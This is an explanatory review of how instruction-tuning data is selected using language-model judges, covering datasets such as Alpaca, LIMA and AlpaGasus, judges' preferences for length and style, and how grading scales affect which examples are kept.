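# Selecting instruction-tuning data with language-model judges, and the style preferences the judges bring

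## What instruction-tuning data is, and what selecting it does

Instruction tuning further trains a pretrained language model on instructions paired with answers to imitate. Many researchers call it supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in very large amounts of text, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. Instruction tuning teaches it to respond with an answer. The practice grew out of collections such as FLAN and T0, which recast many language tasks as written instructions. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as now standard in language modeling.

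Since 2023, much research has studied how to discard most of this data. Researchers grade each example in a large set, often with another language model, and train only on those with the highest grades. Training then costs less, and the resulting model often does as well or better. But the grades may reflect more than correctness. If a grader favors length, a confident tone or prose like its own, the selected examples will have more of those traits, and the model trained on them will imitate them.

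### One example, and what training does with it

An example is one instruction with its answer. In a made-up one, the instruction is "What is the capital of Tanzania?" and the answer is "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma." Some datasets add an input, such as a passage to summarize. Software joins the parts into a single sequence of tokens, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Training adjusts the model so that the given answer becomes more probable. Only the answer's tokens count toward the loss, the number that training pushes down, as Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, set out in their survey of data selection:

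loss = −Σ log P(answer token | instruction, earlier answer tokens)

The formula has no term for truth, so training would run the same way if the wrong answer, "Dar es Salaam", replaced "Dodoma". The model learns to imitate the answer's length, opening phrase, bullet points and use or omission of "I think" in the same way that it learns to imitate the fact. Alpaca, an early and much-copied instruction-tuned model from Stanford, did name Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital, and Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, presented the error as an example of hallucination. The error may have come from the pretrained model as easily as from the tuning data.

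### Who wrote the answers

The pool is the full set of examples that a method selects from. Six pools are common in this literature, and only one has answers written by people.

Alpaca's pool has 52,002 examples. Taori and colleagues began with 175 instruction-answer pairs that people had written, and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce new instructions and answers for under $500. *WizardLM* (2023) built its pool by having ChatGPT rewrite Alpaca's instructions over four rounds, usually making them harder by adding a constraint or more steps of reasoning, until there were 250,000. ChatGPT also wrote the answers. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) created UltraChat without human writers, as they describe in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*. One ChatGPT played the user and another replied, producing about 1.5 million dialogues.

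ShareGPT is a website where people post their conversations with ChatGPT, so real users wrote the instructions and ChatGPT wrote the answers. LMSYS, a university research group, used about 70,000 of these conversations to train the chatbot in *Vicuna* (2023).

Dolly is the human-written pool. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote its 15,000 pairs without ChatGPT's help. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), the company's chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, said there were close to 5,000 writers in 40 countries and acknowledged that his workforce does not fully represent the world's population.

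Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* from 63,967 instructions in six existing datasets, whose sources include UltraChat, ShareGPT and WizardLM's method. For each instruction, four models drawn at random from a group of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models, each wrote an answer. GPT-4 then graded every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, so anyone selecting data from UltraFeedback can use the existing grades.

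OpenAI's models wrote most of the answers in these pools and have also done much of the grading. Answer length also differs a good deal between pools. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) measured an average answer length of 65 tokens in Alpaca, 91 in Dolly and 358 in a public copy of ShareGPT. If a researcher merges the three and keeps the longest answers, most of them will come from ShareGPT, regardless of the quality of the other two.

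Some selection has usually happened before any grading starts. WizardLM's developers discarded a rewritten instruction if ChatGPT's answer contained the word "sorry" and ran to fewer than 80 words, because such an answer often meant the model could not handle the instruction. The rule is a sensible way to catch failures, but it also filters the data by length and tone.

### Judges, scorers and the rule for keeping

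A judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare answers. It may see one answer at a time or several together. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts judges' possible outputs into scores, rankings and selections. A scorer is a smaller model trained to predict a judge's grades. Scorers cost less to run over a large pool, which is why the Deita project uses them. The number a judge or scorer gives an example is the example's quality score, which researchers use as a stand-in for how good the example is to train on.

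Researchers can select examples without a language-model judge. They can compute a difficulty score, such as IFD (instruction-following difficulty), from a model's own prediction losses. The score is meant to show how much a model can learn from an example. People can also choose the examples themselves, as they did for the LIMA dataset. The keep fraction is the share of the pool that is selected, and the student is the model trained on the selected examples.

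Most automatic selection comes down to one line. Call the pool V, the score of an example q(x) and the threshold τ. The kept set K is then

K = {x ∈ V : q(x) ≥ τ}

*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) states its rule in this form, using scores from ChatGPT. A researcher can also choose the fraction of examples to keep and set the threshold τ at the matching percentile. Both versions select the same examples except where many examples tie, which happens often when a judge grades in whole or half points.

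A researcher would like to know each example's training value, meaning how much better the student becomes for having seen it. Measuring that directly would require training the student with and without each example, tens of thousands of times over, so researchers use the score q(x) as a proxy. Qin and colleagues define a high-quality response as correct, coherent and pertinent to the instruction, with no mention of length. But the threshold is applied only to the score, so any feature that raises q(x) also raises the chance that x is kept, whether or not the researcher had that feature in mind.

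### How a weak preference grows under a strict cut

Animal breeders have long calculated how much selecting for one trait will change another. For example, they might breed from the top tenth of a herd by milk yield and calculate how much some other trait will change as a result. The same calculation applies to selecting answers from a pool.

Let Z be the score and T some trait of the answer, such as its length, both measured in standard deviations from the pool's average. Assume that the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Then among examples with a given score z, the average of T is ρz. Now keep only the examples with Z ≥ c, where c is the cutoff that leaves a fraction p of the pool. Averaging ρz over the survivors gives

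E[T | Z ≥ c] = ρ · E[Z | Z ≥ c] = ρ · φ(c) / p

where φ is the standard normal density. The last step holds because the integral of zφ(z) from c upward is φ(c). The factor φ(c)/p is the selection intensity. It is the average score of the survivors, in standard deviations above the pool's average, and it depends only on the keep fraction.

Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality and 0.3 with length. Both numbers are invented for illustration.

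| Keep fraction | Selection intensity | Shift in quality (ρ = 0.5, invented) | Shift in length (ρ = 0.3, invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Top 10% | 1.76 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Top 2% | 2.42 | 1.21 | 0.73 |

With a keep fraction of 10%, the kept set averages 0.88 standard deviations above the pool in quality and 0.53 above it in length. If the pool's answers averaged 100 words with a standard deviation of 40 (also invented), the kept answers would average about 121 words. Even a correlation of 0.1, which is hard to see on a scatter plot, shifts average length by 0.24 standard deviations when only the top 2% are kept, as much as a correlation of 0.3 does when half the pool is kept.

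In this model, a stricter cut increases both quality and length, and the shift in length is always 0.6 of the shift in quality. The gains shrink as the cut gets stricter. Going from the top 10% to the top 2% discards four-fifths of the remaining examples but raises the intensity by only 0.66.

Real scores are not normally distributed. Many judges grade on a scale with only a few steps, and answer lengths have a long upper tail, so the figures in the table are only a rough guide to the size of the effect. The direction is more reliable, because a higher threshold selects answers with more of the trait on average as long as the trait's average rises steadily with the score.

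The correlation of 0.3 between score and length does not establish that the judge has a length preference, meaning a tendency to grade longer answers higher when their content is no better. Suppose that in the pool, quality correlates with length at 0.6 and the judge's scores correlate with quality at 0.5. A judge that responds only to quality, with some random error, will then produce scores that correlate with length at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If quality and length are unrelated in the pool, the whole 0.3 must come from length itself or from something correlated with it. The kept set ends up 0.53 standard deviations longer in both cases.

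### What the judge grades higher, what the set contains, what the student learns

Papers on data selection often treat these three questions as one, but each needs its own evidence. To find out what the judge grades higher, a researcher has to show it answers that differ in one respect, such as "Dodoma" and the same fact spread over three sentences. To find out what the kept set contains, the researcher compares it with the pool on average length, the share of answers with bullet points, and the share with errors. To find out what the student learns, the researcher has to train one and test it, preferably alongside a random baseline, which is a student trained on the same number of examples drawn at random from the pool.

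A judge's length preference, even a strong one, will have little effect on selection from a pool whose answers are all about the same length. The makeup of a pool can also weaken the link between style and quality. Cui and colleagues tried to do this in UltraFeedback by including models of several sizes from the same family, so that both good and bad answers would share that family's style. This changes the answers GPT-4 grades but doesn't remove any bias in its grading.

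A student model also doesn't automatically take on the style of its training set. Alpaca did: Taori and colleagues noticed that its answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, and attributed this to the short outputs of text-davinci-003 in its training data. But in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt (2024) found that a model trained on a narrow kind of data, such as poetry, could still follow instructions broadly and write, for example, a recipe. When an instruction was very unlike the training data, the answer did not take on that data's style. Even models trained on answers without instructions learned to follow instructions, which suggests that the pretrained model already had much of the ability. How much a model imitates the style of its training examples seems to depend on how similar a request is to them. The general-purpose pools cover most of what people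 ask a chatbot, so the Alpaca result is probably the better guide to them.

### What the common tests measure

Three tests recur in this work. In MT-Bench, a model answers multi-turn questions and GPT-4 grades the replies (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, 2023). The original AlpacaEval reports a model's win rate, the share of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 prefers its answer to one from text-davinci-003. MMLU measures factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level, with no credit for style.

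Two of the three therefore use a judge, and the results can disagree. Wang and colleagues tuned the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, Meta's open pretrained model, on each of a dozen datasets. The model tuned on ShareGPT won 70.5% of its AlpacaEval comparisons and scored 49.3 on MMLU. The model tuned on FLAN V2, whose answers average only 31 tokens, won 3.2% of its comparisons but scored 50.6 on MMLU. Across models, the win rate rose with the number of different tokens in the models' answers, and Wang and colleagues warned that tests like AlpacaEval may hide differences in capability.

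GPT-4 may still be right about the FLAN student, since a person who asks an open question usually wants more than a phrase, and MMLU doesn't measure that. But when one judge picks the training examples and a similar judge grades the student, a preference they share will raise the student's score even if its answers are no more correct. In its first trial of GPT-4 as a judge, LMSYS had already noticed that the model was "not very good at judging coding/math tasks", where wrong answers are easiest to identify conclusively.

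## Deciding how small the set can be: LIMA and selection by hand

The case for very small instruction-tuning sets rests largely on one dataset. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on exactly 1,000 examples, with no further tuning, and the resulting chatbot was competitive with commercial products.

Community websites supplied 750 of the examples: 400 from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing. The researchers wrote another 200. They took the last 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks, and lightly edited some of them.

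They wanted varied instructions but answers in a single style, that of a helpful AI assistant. Much of the work of getting there fell to simple rules. From Stack Exchange they took the top answer to a question if its score was at least 10, then dropped answers under 1,200 characters or over 4,096, answers in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers. In wikiHow articles they changed the opening "This article" to "The following answer". In their own answers they usually acknowledged the question before answering it, because early trials suggested that a consistent format helped. (Later researchers turned uniform style into an automatic selection rule.)

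Based on the average lengths Zhou and colleagues give for each source, these choices produced answers averaging about 685 tokens, roughly ten times Alpaca's 65. So selection by hand can favor length too, in this case because the selection rules set a minimum length.

### What the evaluations found

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003. These figures include ties, so GPT-4 won outright more than half the time. LIMA also did better than a 65-billion-parameter model trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. When GPT-4 repeated the comparisons, it agreed with the crowd workers 78% of the time, close to the 82% agreement among the workers themselves. The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers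 by hand and judged that 88% met the prompt's requirements and 50% were excellent.

To find out why so few examples were enough, Zhou and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models and had ChatGPT grade their answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6:

- **Quality.** A student trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples scored about half a point higher than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered ones.
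- **Diversity.** Stack Exchange's varied questions gave better results than the same number of wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions.
- **Quantity.** Increasing the filtered Stack Exchange data up to sixteenfold made no clear difference.

The half-point difference in ChatGPT's grades for the quality comparison could reflect better content, a style that ChatGPT grades higher, or both, because the filters selected for length and tone as well as votes. The diversity comparison is also hard to interpret, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, because the two websites differ in more than the variety of their questions.

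### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained the results with their superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (here, tuning a model to act as an assistant) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set should be enough, because a few examples can demonstrate a format.

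Their experiment with dialogue fits this well. LIMA's 1,000 examples contained no conversations, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns of live chat. The researchers then added 30 dialogues, which can hardly have taught the model much about the world, and retrained it. The retrained model failed in 1 of 46 turns.

If the hypothesis is right, the person or judge choosing the examples is mostly choosing a style. A student would not learn much geography from a thousand answers, right or wrong, but it would pick up how they are written. In the selection calculation from the previous section, the accidental shift in length would pass to the student nearly in full, while much of the intended shift in correctness would not. Consistent with this, a student trained simply on a pool's longest answers later beat one trained on LIMA.

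### Copying the style without the accuracy

None of LIMA's main comparisons used a test with an answer key. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed how much this omission can matter in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, mostly from ShareGPT. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the answers from the best of these models as at least as good as ChatGPT's.

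This training made the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA less factually accurate. Its score on Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. But its style came to match ChatGPT's almost completely. GPT-4 classed 57% of the untuned model's answers as authoritative in tone and 98% of the tuned model's, the same share as for ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned model also did so 13% of the time and the tuned model 81%. GPT-4's ratings of the students followed the same trends as the crowd workers', so using GPT-4 as the judge instead of people did not reveal the loss of accuracy.

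Gudibande and colleagues agree with Zhou and colleagues that pretraining is the main source of a model's abilities, but the two groups differ over what high ratings show. Gudibande and colleagues also found that narrow data can raise accuracy. Training the same LLaMA model on 6,000 short factual questions and answers generated by ChatGPT raised its Natural Questions score from 20 to 27. The model may have gained new knowledge or become better at retrieving what it already had.

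In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) trained two open models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on LIMA and on "Instruct" datasets of 56,000 to 59,000 examples, whose answers tend to be shorter and more like quiz answers. GPT-4 preferred the MPT-30B model trained on LIMA to the one trained on the full Instruct set in 60.7% of comparisons, but the LIMA-trained model did worse on a set of 34 standard tests.

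The size of the training set was not the cause. The larger model did as well on the tests with a random 1,000 examples from the Instruct set as with all 56,200, and the smaller model did as well with a random 5,000. But GPT-4 preferred the LIMA student to the one trained on those random 1,000 in 79.5% of comparisons. The two students had the same base model and the same number of examples, so they differed in the kind of example. Jha and colleagues noticed that the LIMA students wrote wordier answers with more bullet points, and said that GPT-4 may simply prefer verbose answers, but they did not measure this.

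Students trained on LIMA plus the small Instruct sample scored close to the full Instruct students on the standard tests. GPT-4 preferred the smaller of these combined-data students to its LIMA-only counterpart 65.1% of the time, and the larger to its counterpart 46.7% of the time.

### Testing the hypothesis on reasoning

The most direct challenge came from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They trained Llama-3 8B on LIMA, and separately on 1,000 examples of the task to be tested. The two tasks were GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and SubQA, whose questions require combining several facts. GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers.

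| Test | Accuracy, LIMA student | Accuracy, task student | Judge preferred LIMA student | Judge preferred task student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On the math problems, the judge overwhelmingly preferred a student that got 85% of them wrong. On SubQA its preference matched accuracy, so the judge does not always favor style over correctness. But a researcher could not tell from the win rates alone whether the preferred student was also the more accurate one.

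Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the amount of task data. Formatting errors largely stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis would predict, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. Accuracy P followed a power law in the number of examples D:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here b is a constant fitted for each model and task. Each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, 2^(1/b), with no plateau in the range they tested. Zhou and colleagues had found a plateau, but in helpfulness grades given by ChatGPT. The rising accuracy contradicts the idea that a small set is enough to bring out all of a model's abilities. It does not prove that tuning creates an ability, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow that the model may instead learn to apply one it already has.

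Two papers from early 2025 then suggested that small sets could be enough even for competition mathematics. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write a reasoning trace (step-by-step working) and an answer for each. They removed questions with formatting faults and those that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then sampled 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 questions across 50 subject areas, favoring those with long traces, which they took as a sign of difficulty.

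Their student, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024, a US mathematics contest. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3% but took 394 GPU hours instead of 7. Training on 1,000 randomly selected examples gave 36.7%, which is four problems fewer than careful selection on a contest of only 30. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, careful selection gave 93.0% and random selection 90.6%.

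In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose 817 problems from tens of millions and trained the same student on them, raising its AIME score to 57.1%. Training it instead on 100,000 random examples from NuminaMath, a large public collection, left it at 6.5%, below its score before training. An older model of the same size and architecture, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, reached only 10.0% after training on the 817 problems. Ye and colleagues attribute the gap between the two models to the newer one's richer pretraining in mathematics and code. That probably explains most of it, though the models' earlier instruction tuning may have differed too. Because the student had already been instruction-tuned, neither LIMO nor s1 shows that a thousand examples can turn a raw pretrained model into a strong reasoner.

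Correct answers seem to matter little in such sets. A language-model grader marked only 53.6% of the answers in the s1 set correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones on purpose, to teach the process of reasoning. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, found that training on incorrect examples had little effect, but that the structure of the reasoning was critical. A survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cites similar work in which training on reasoning paraphrased by a model, even with errors, could work better than training on handmade examples.

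"Style" here means how well a solution explains and checks its steps, rather than how confident it sounds. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to 500 problems by this kind of style, and student models trained on the best group beat those trained on the worst by about 15 points on AIME. Checking one's work is a habit of form, but it also leads to more right answers. Students trained on the better solutions also wrote longer answers, so a selector that favors length may be selecting for something useful in this domain. However, Yu and colleagues describe evidence that accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that the best length is greater for harder tasks and smaller for more capable models.

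### Where the hypothesis stands

Part of the dispute comes from the hypothesis being vague about "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced those words with a quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a pretrained model θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

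The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the model's weights. The hypothesis is then that a good pretrained model makes this length small for many hard tasks.

It does well by that measure. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the pretrained Olmo3-32B's score on GSM8K from under 30% to 72.2%. Getting the last of the available performance can take a far longer program. The smaller SmolLM3 kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. No one can compute the true shortest length, so all these lengths are upper bounds.

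This version is easier to defend than the original, partly because it is weaker. It allows that the best performance may need a great deal of data, which is consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' results, and that tuning may teach more than formats. The original claim fairly describes how a model learns to chat, but it is too strong as an account of everything tuning does. For data selection, this means that a student model can learn the selector's style preferences from the first hundred or so examples, while its accuracy may still depend on how many relevant examples remain after selection.

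### When a thousand examples are enough

About a thousand examples will usually give a strong pretrained model a consistent format and a conversational manner. They can also bring out a difficult skill if pretraining covered it thoroughly and the examples closely resemble the task. One quick way to test for such a skill is to put a few worked examples in the untuned model's prompt. If performance improves sharply, the model probably has the skill already, and a small set has a good chance of working.

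A thousand examples are unlikely to be enough when the model lacks the underlying knowledge or when the last few points of accuracy matter. Muennighoff and colleagues list a model trained on 800,000 reasoning examples that scored 72.6% on AIME, well above the 50.0% their own model scored. Smaller models may also need more examples. Zhou and colleagues found that training a 7-billion-parameter model was more stable with at least 2,000. A selected subset does not always beat the full data. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) derives conditions under which it does, and these depend on how much data there is and how good it is.

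A researcher can train models on random samples of, say, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples and score each model on a test with an answer key. If accuracy is still climbing at 4,000, then 1,000 is probably too few, even if a judge's win rate leveled off much earlier. If the model has to both chat well and answer correctly, a sensible starting point is Jha and colleagues' mixture of 1,000 conversational examples and 1,000 to 5,000 examples from the tasks it will face.

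## Asking a language model to grade every example

Zhou and colleagues chose LIMA's examples with hand-made rules and a lot of reading, which few people would want to repeat for a pool of 50,000 examples. Two months later, Chen and colleagues introduced AlpaGasus, which uses ChatGPT instead of human readers. It is the simplest form of selection with a judge. ChatGPT gives each example one grade, and AlpaGasus keeps the examples whose grades meet a single threshold.

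### How AlpaGasus graded Alpaca

Chen and colleagues showed ChatGPT each of Alpaca's 52,002 examples separately, with its instruction, any input and its answer. They asked it to rate the answer's accuracy from 0 to 5 on the first line, then explain the rating. After looking at a histogram of the grades, they set the threshold at 4.5, which kept 9,229 examples, or 17.75% of the pool. They trained LLaMA on those examples with the same script and settings used for Alpaca. On Dolly, a dataset with human-written answers, the same threshold kept 2,996 of 15,000 examples.

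The researchers graded accuracy because they thought it came closest to what people expect of an answer. When they replaced "accuracy" with "helpfulness" in the prompt, only about 2,000 Alpaca examples passed, less than a quarter as many as before.

ChatGPT graded in half points, and most of its grades fell on very few values. Lowering the threshold from 4.5 to 4 raised the share of Alpaca examples kept from 18% to 75%, or about 39,000 examples, so roughly 30,000 had a grade of exactly 4. To keep a share between 18% and 75%, the researchers would have needed another way to choose among examples with equal grades. Dolly's grades were similarly concentrated, with 8,948 answers scoring 4, 2,981 scoring 4.5 and only 15 scoring 5.

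### What the judge marked down

ChatGPT's explanations give some idea of what "accuracy" meant in practice. Short correct answers could get the full score of 5. "George Washington" did, as the answer to who was the first US president, and so did "Good luck", as a translation of "Bonne chance".

ChatGPT graded answers to open-ended instructions differently. Chen and colleagues print five answers that scored 4, just below the cutoff. For all five, ChatGPT cited missing detail and named no error. One instruction asked for at least seven crops grown in California. The answer listed exactly seven, all correct, and lost a point because it "could have provided a more comprehensive list". A one-line definition of a bicameral legislature, which ChatGPT called accurate, lost a point for not giving more information or examples.

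Some answers that passed had faults. A list of non-alcoholic drinks scored 4.5 although it included milkshakes twice. A one-day itinerary for New Delhi also scored 4.5, although it misspelled the Chandni Chowk market as "Chandi Chowk" throughout. ChatGPT suggested adding opening hours to improve the itinerary.

The researchers chose which handful of examples to print, and one of them suggests the opposite, since an answer about why the sky is blue lost half a point partly for being lengthy. The judge's explanations are also weak evidence of why it gave its grades. A language model writes one token at a time, and here it wrote the score first, so the explanation justifies a score it had already given.

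Other researchers had GPT-4 answer the same Alpaca instructions, and ChatGPT graded this second dataset too. It passed 13,721 of the answers, or 26%, compared with 18% of the original answers from the weaker text-davinci-003. If a cutoff of 4.5 separated right answers from wrong ones, far more of GPT-4's answers should have passed. The cutoff seems to select for fuller answers at least as much as it removes errors. Fuller answers to open questions are often better, but they aren't necessarily more accurate, and they are usually longer.

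### How the students did

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their students' answers on four sets of instructions, 730 in all. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and a student won only if it won both times, or won once and tied once. At both 7 and 13 billion parameters, the student trained on the selected 9,229 examples beat Alpaca on all four sets, and it also beat a random baseline. When Claude 2 graded the training examples instead of ChatGPT, a student trained on about 8,000 selected examples beat Alpaca on three of the four sets. Deita's developers later found that direct grading did worse than random selection.

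For these comparisons, the researchers prompted GPT-4 to rate "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details". If ChatGPT had removed training answers for lacking detail, the student would have learned to supply more of it, which GPT-4 was instructed to reward. The researchers repeated the comparisons with a prompt instructing GPT-4 not to let length influence its verdict, and their student still won on every set. This helps only a little, because the second prompt also lists level of detail among the things to consider, and a model told to ignore length may not do so.

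The human study is better evidence, though small. Three people compared the 13-billion-parameter student with Alpaca on 160 prompts, and a majority vote decided each comparison. The student won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. A split of 63 to 33 would be very unlikely if the two models were equally good, so people preferred the model trained on selected data. The study didn't compare the student with the random baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the grades.

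Results are more mixed on tests with an answer key. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, DROP tests reasoning about a passage, and HumanEval runs the Python functions a model writes.

| Test, 7B student | Random 9k | Selected 9k | All 52k |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 |
| BBH | 31.89 | 33.76 | 33.01 |
| DROP | 25.88 | 26.03 | 25.87 |
| HumanEval | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 |

The selected examples beat the random ones on all four tests, and did so again at 13 billion parameters. MMLU doesn't measure style, so the gain there of nearly two points suggests that ChatGPT's grades held some information about which examples are good to learn from. But the full pool did better still on MMLU. Cutting the data to 9,229 random examples lowered the score by almost four points, and choosing the same number by grade recovered about half of that loss. Each student model made the same number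 of passes over its data, so the one trained on all 52,002 examples took more than five times as many training steps, which may explain part of its lead.

The size of the kept set also mattered. When Chen and colleagues trained on a random third or two-thirds of the selected examples, the students got worse, and it took about 6,000 examples to match Alpaca in GPT-4's comparisons. LIMA found that helpfulness grades plateaued as the training set grew, but no such plateau appeared here. Training the 7-billion-parameter model took 14 minutes instead of 80, though the money saved was modest, with the cost falling from $27.31 to $4.78.

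### The missing code

GPT-4 compared the smaller AlpaGasus student with Alpaca on a set of instructions divided into 29 skills. AlpaGasus did at least as well on 22 of them but showed no advantage on the other seven, which included writing code. Chen and colleagues found 718 examples in the pool that mention Python, Java, C++ or C#, of which 85 had passed the threshold. The judge had removed 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of the whole pool.

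The difference between those rates is small, but it noticeably reduced the number of coding examples. About 127 would have survived at the average rate. The researchers sensibly concluded that a selected set needs a balance of subjects, but they didn't test their explanation by putting the coding examples back. The weakness also doesn't appear on HumanEval, where the selected-data student scored half a point higher than Alpaca, a difference of about one problem in 164. With 218 instructions spread over 29 skills, each skill's result rests on only seven or eight comparisons on average.

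ChatGPT's accuracy grades removed too much code, but a different grader can leave too much in. *Fixing It in Post*, a 2025 comparison of open training sets, describes grades from a reward model, which is trained to rate the quality of an answer with a single number. In the Tulu dataset, almost all math and coding answers scored zero or higher, while answers to requests for information centered near zero, with some well below. According to the paper, a threshold of 0 or 1 would leave a set dominated by math and code.

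In both cases the problem comes from comparing grades across subjects. A 4 for a Python function and a 4 for a poem may not mean the same thing, but a single threshold treats them as equal. Ranking examples within each subject and keeping a set share of each avoids this, but it requires choosing the shares.

### How many grades a scale really has

Chen and colleagues suspected that their scale was too coarse and left other scales for later work. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, ran the most careful test so far. They took 4,000 instructions from UltraFeedback, with 15,406 answers in total. Three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) assessed every answer in five formats. In three, the judge saw one answer at a time and replied with "accept" or "reject", a rating from 1 to 5, or a score from 0 to 100. In the other two, it compared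 answers to the same instruction, either each against one fixed answer or all against each other.

When a judge gave several answers the same top score, Gondara and colleagues chose among them at random. With accept-or-reject scoring, this happened for 77% to 78% of instructions, whichever judge they used.

They also measured how many grades each format really offers. If a share pᵢ of the answers receives grade i, then

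effective levels = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

The sum is the probability that two randomly chosen answers have the same grade. A judge that spread its answers evenly over five grades would have five effective levels. A judge that answered 75 half the time and 85 the other half would have two, even on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Format | Instructions with a tie for top score | Effective levels | Top answer is also GPT-4's top answer |
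|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 77–78% | 1.7–2.0 | 48–51% |
| Rating, 1 to 5 | 60–66% | 3.3–4.2 | 48–58% |
| Score, 0 to 100 | 40–47% | 7.0–9.9 | 54–62% |
| Comparison with a fixed answer | 23–67% | 2.7–3.9 | 40–53% |
| Comparison of all pairs | 4–10% | 13.8–27.7 | 38–54% |

The ranges cover the three judges. The last column uses the grades that came with UltraFeedback. Choosing at random would match GPT-4's top answer 36% of the time.

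The judges used at most 37 of the 101 possible scores from 0 to 100, and mostly kept to multiples of five. DeepSeek gave 70% of the answers a score of 85, 75, 45 or 65. This makes the scale equivalent to 7 to 10 levels by the formula above, or up to 12 by a related one that gives rare grades more weight. It is still two or three times as fine as a rating from 1 to 5. By the same formula, ChatGPT's grades for Dolly in AlpaGasus come to about 2.4 levels.

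A coarse grading scale produces many ties, which limit how strict a cut can be. Suppose a judge accepts half of a pool and a researcher wants only a tenth of the pool. The researcher must then draw that tenth at random from the accepted half, so on average it is no better than the half as a whole. In the breeder's calculation from the first section, the selection intensity stays at 0.80 instead of rising to 1.76. Any unwanted shift toward longer answers also stops growing at that point.

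Some researchers deliberately make their scales coarser. In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025), GPT-4o-mini rates examples from 1 to 10, and the researchers then merge the ratings into six classes, with 1 to 4 in the lowest and 9 and 10 in the highest. Merging the low ratings loses little useful information because those examples would be discarded anyway, but merging 9 and 10 loses more because a strict cut has to choose among those examples.

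Others use a long scale only to separate top-rated examples from the rest. *DKL* (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to rate question-answer pairs about two books from 1 to 10, and dropped every pair rated below 10. This removed about 71% of the pairs that people had labeled ill-formed. Around 70% of all pairs received a 10 and were kept, whereas ChatGPT gave its top grade to only about one Dolly answer in a thousand. A threshold that works for one judge is therefore little help in choosing a threshold for another.

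Even with one judge, the same threshold can mean different things on different scales. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 numerical scales and converted all the grades to a range of 0 to 100. Of these grades, 14.2% differed by more than 10 points from the grade the same answer got on a scale from 0 to 5. Ten points is half a point on that scale, the step between 4 and 4.5 that decided what AlpaGasus kept. The share was 19.9% on tasks that call for judgment, such as writing, and 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers.

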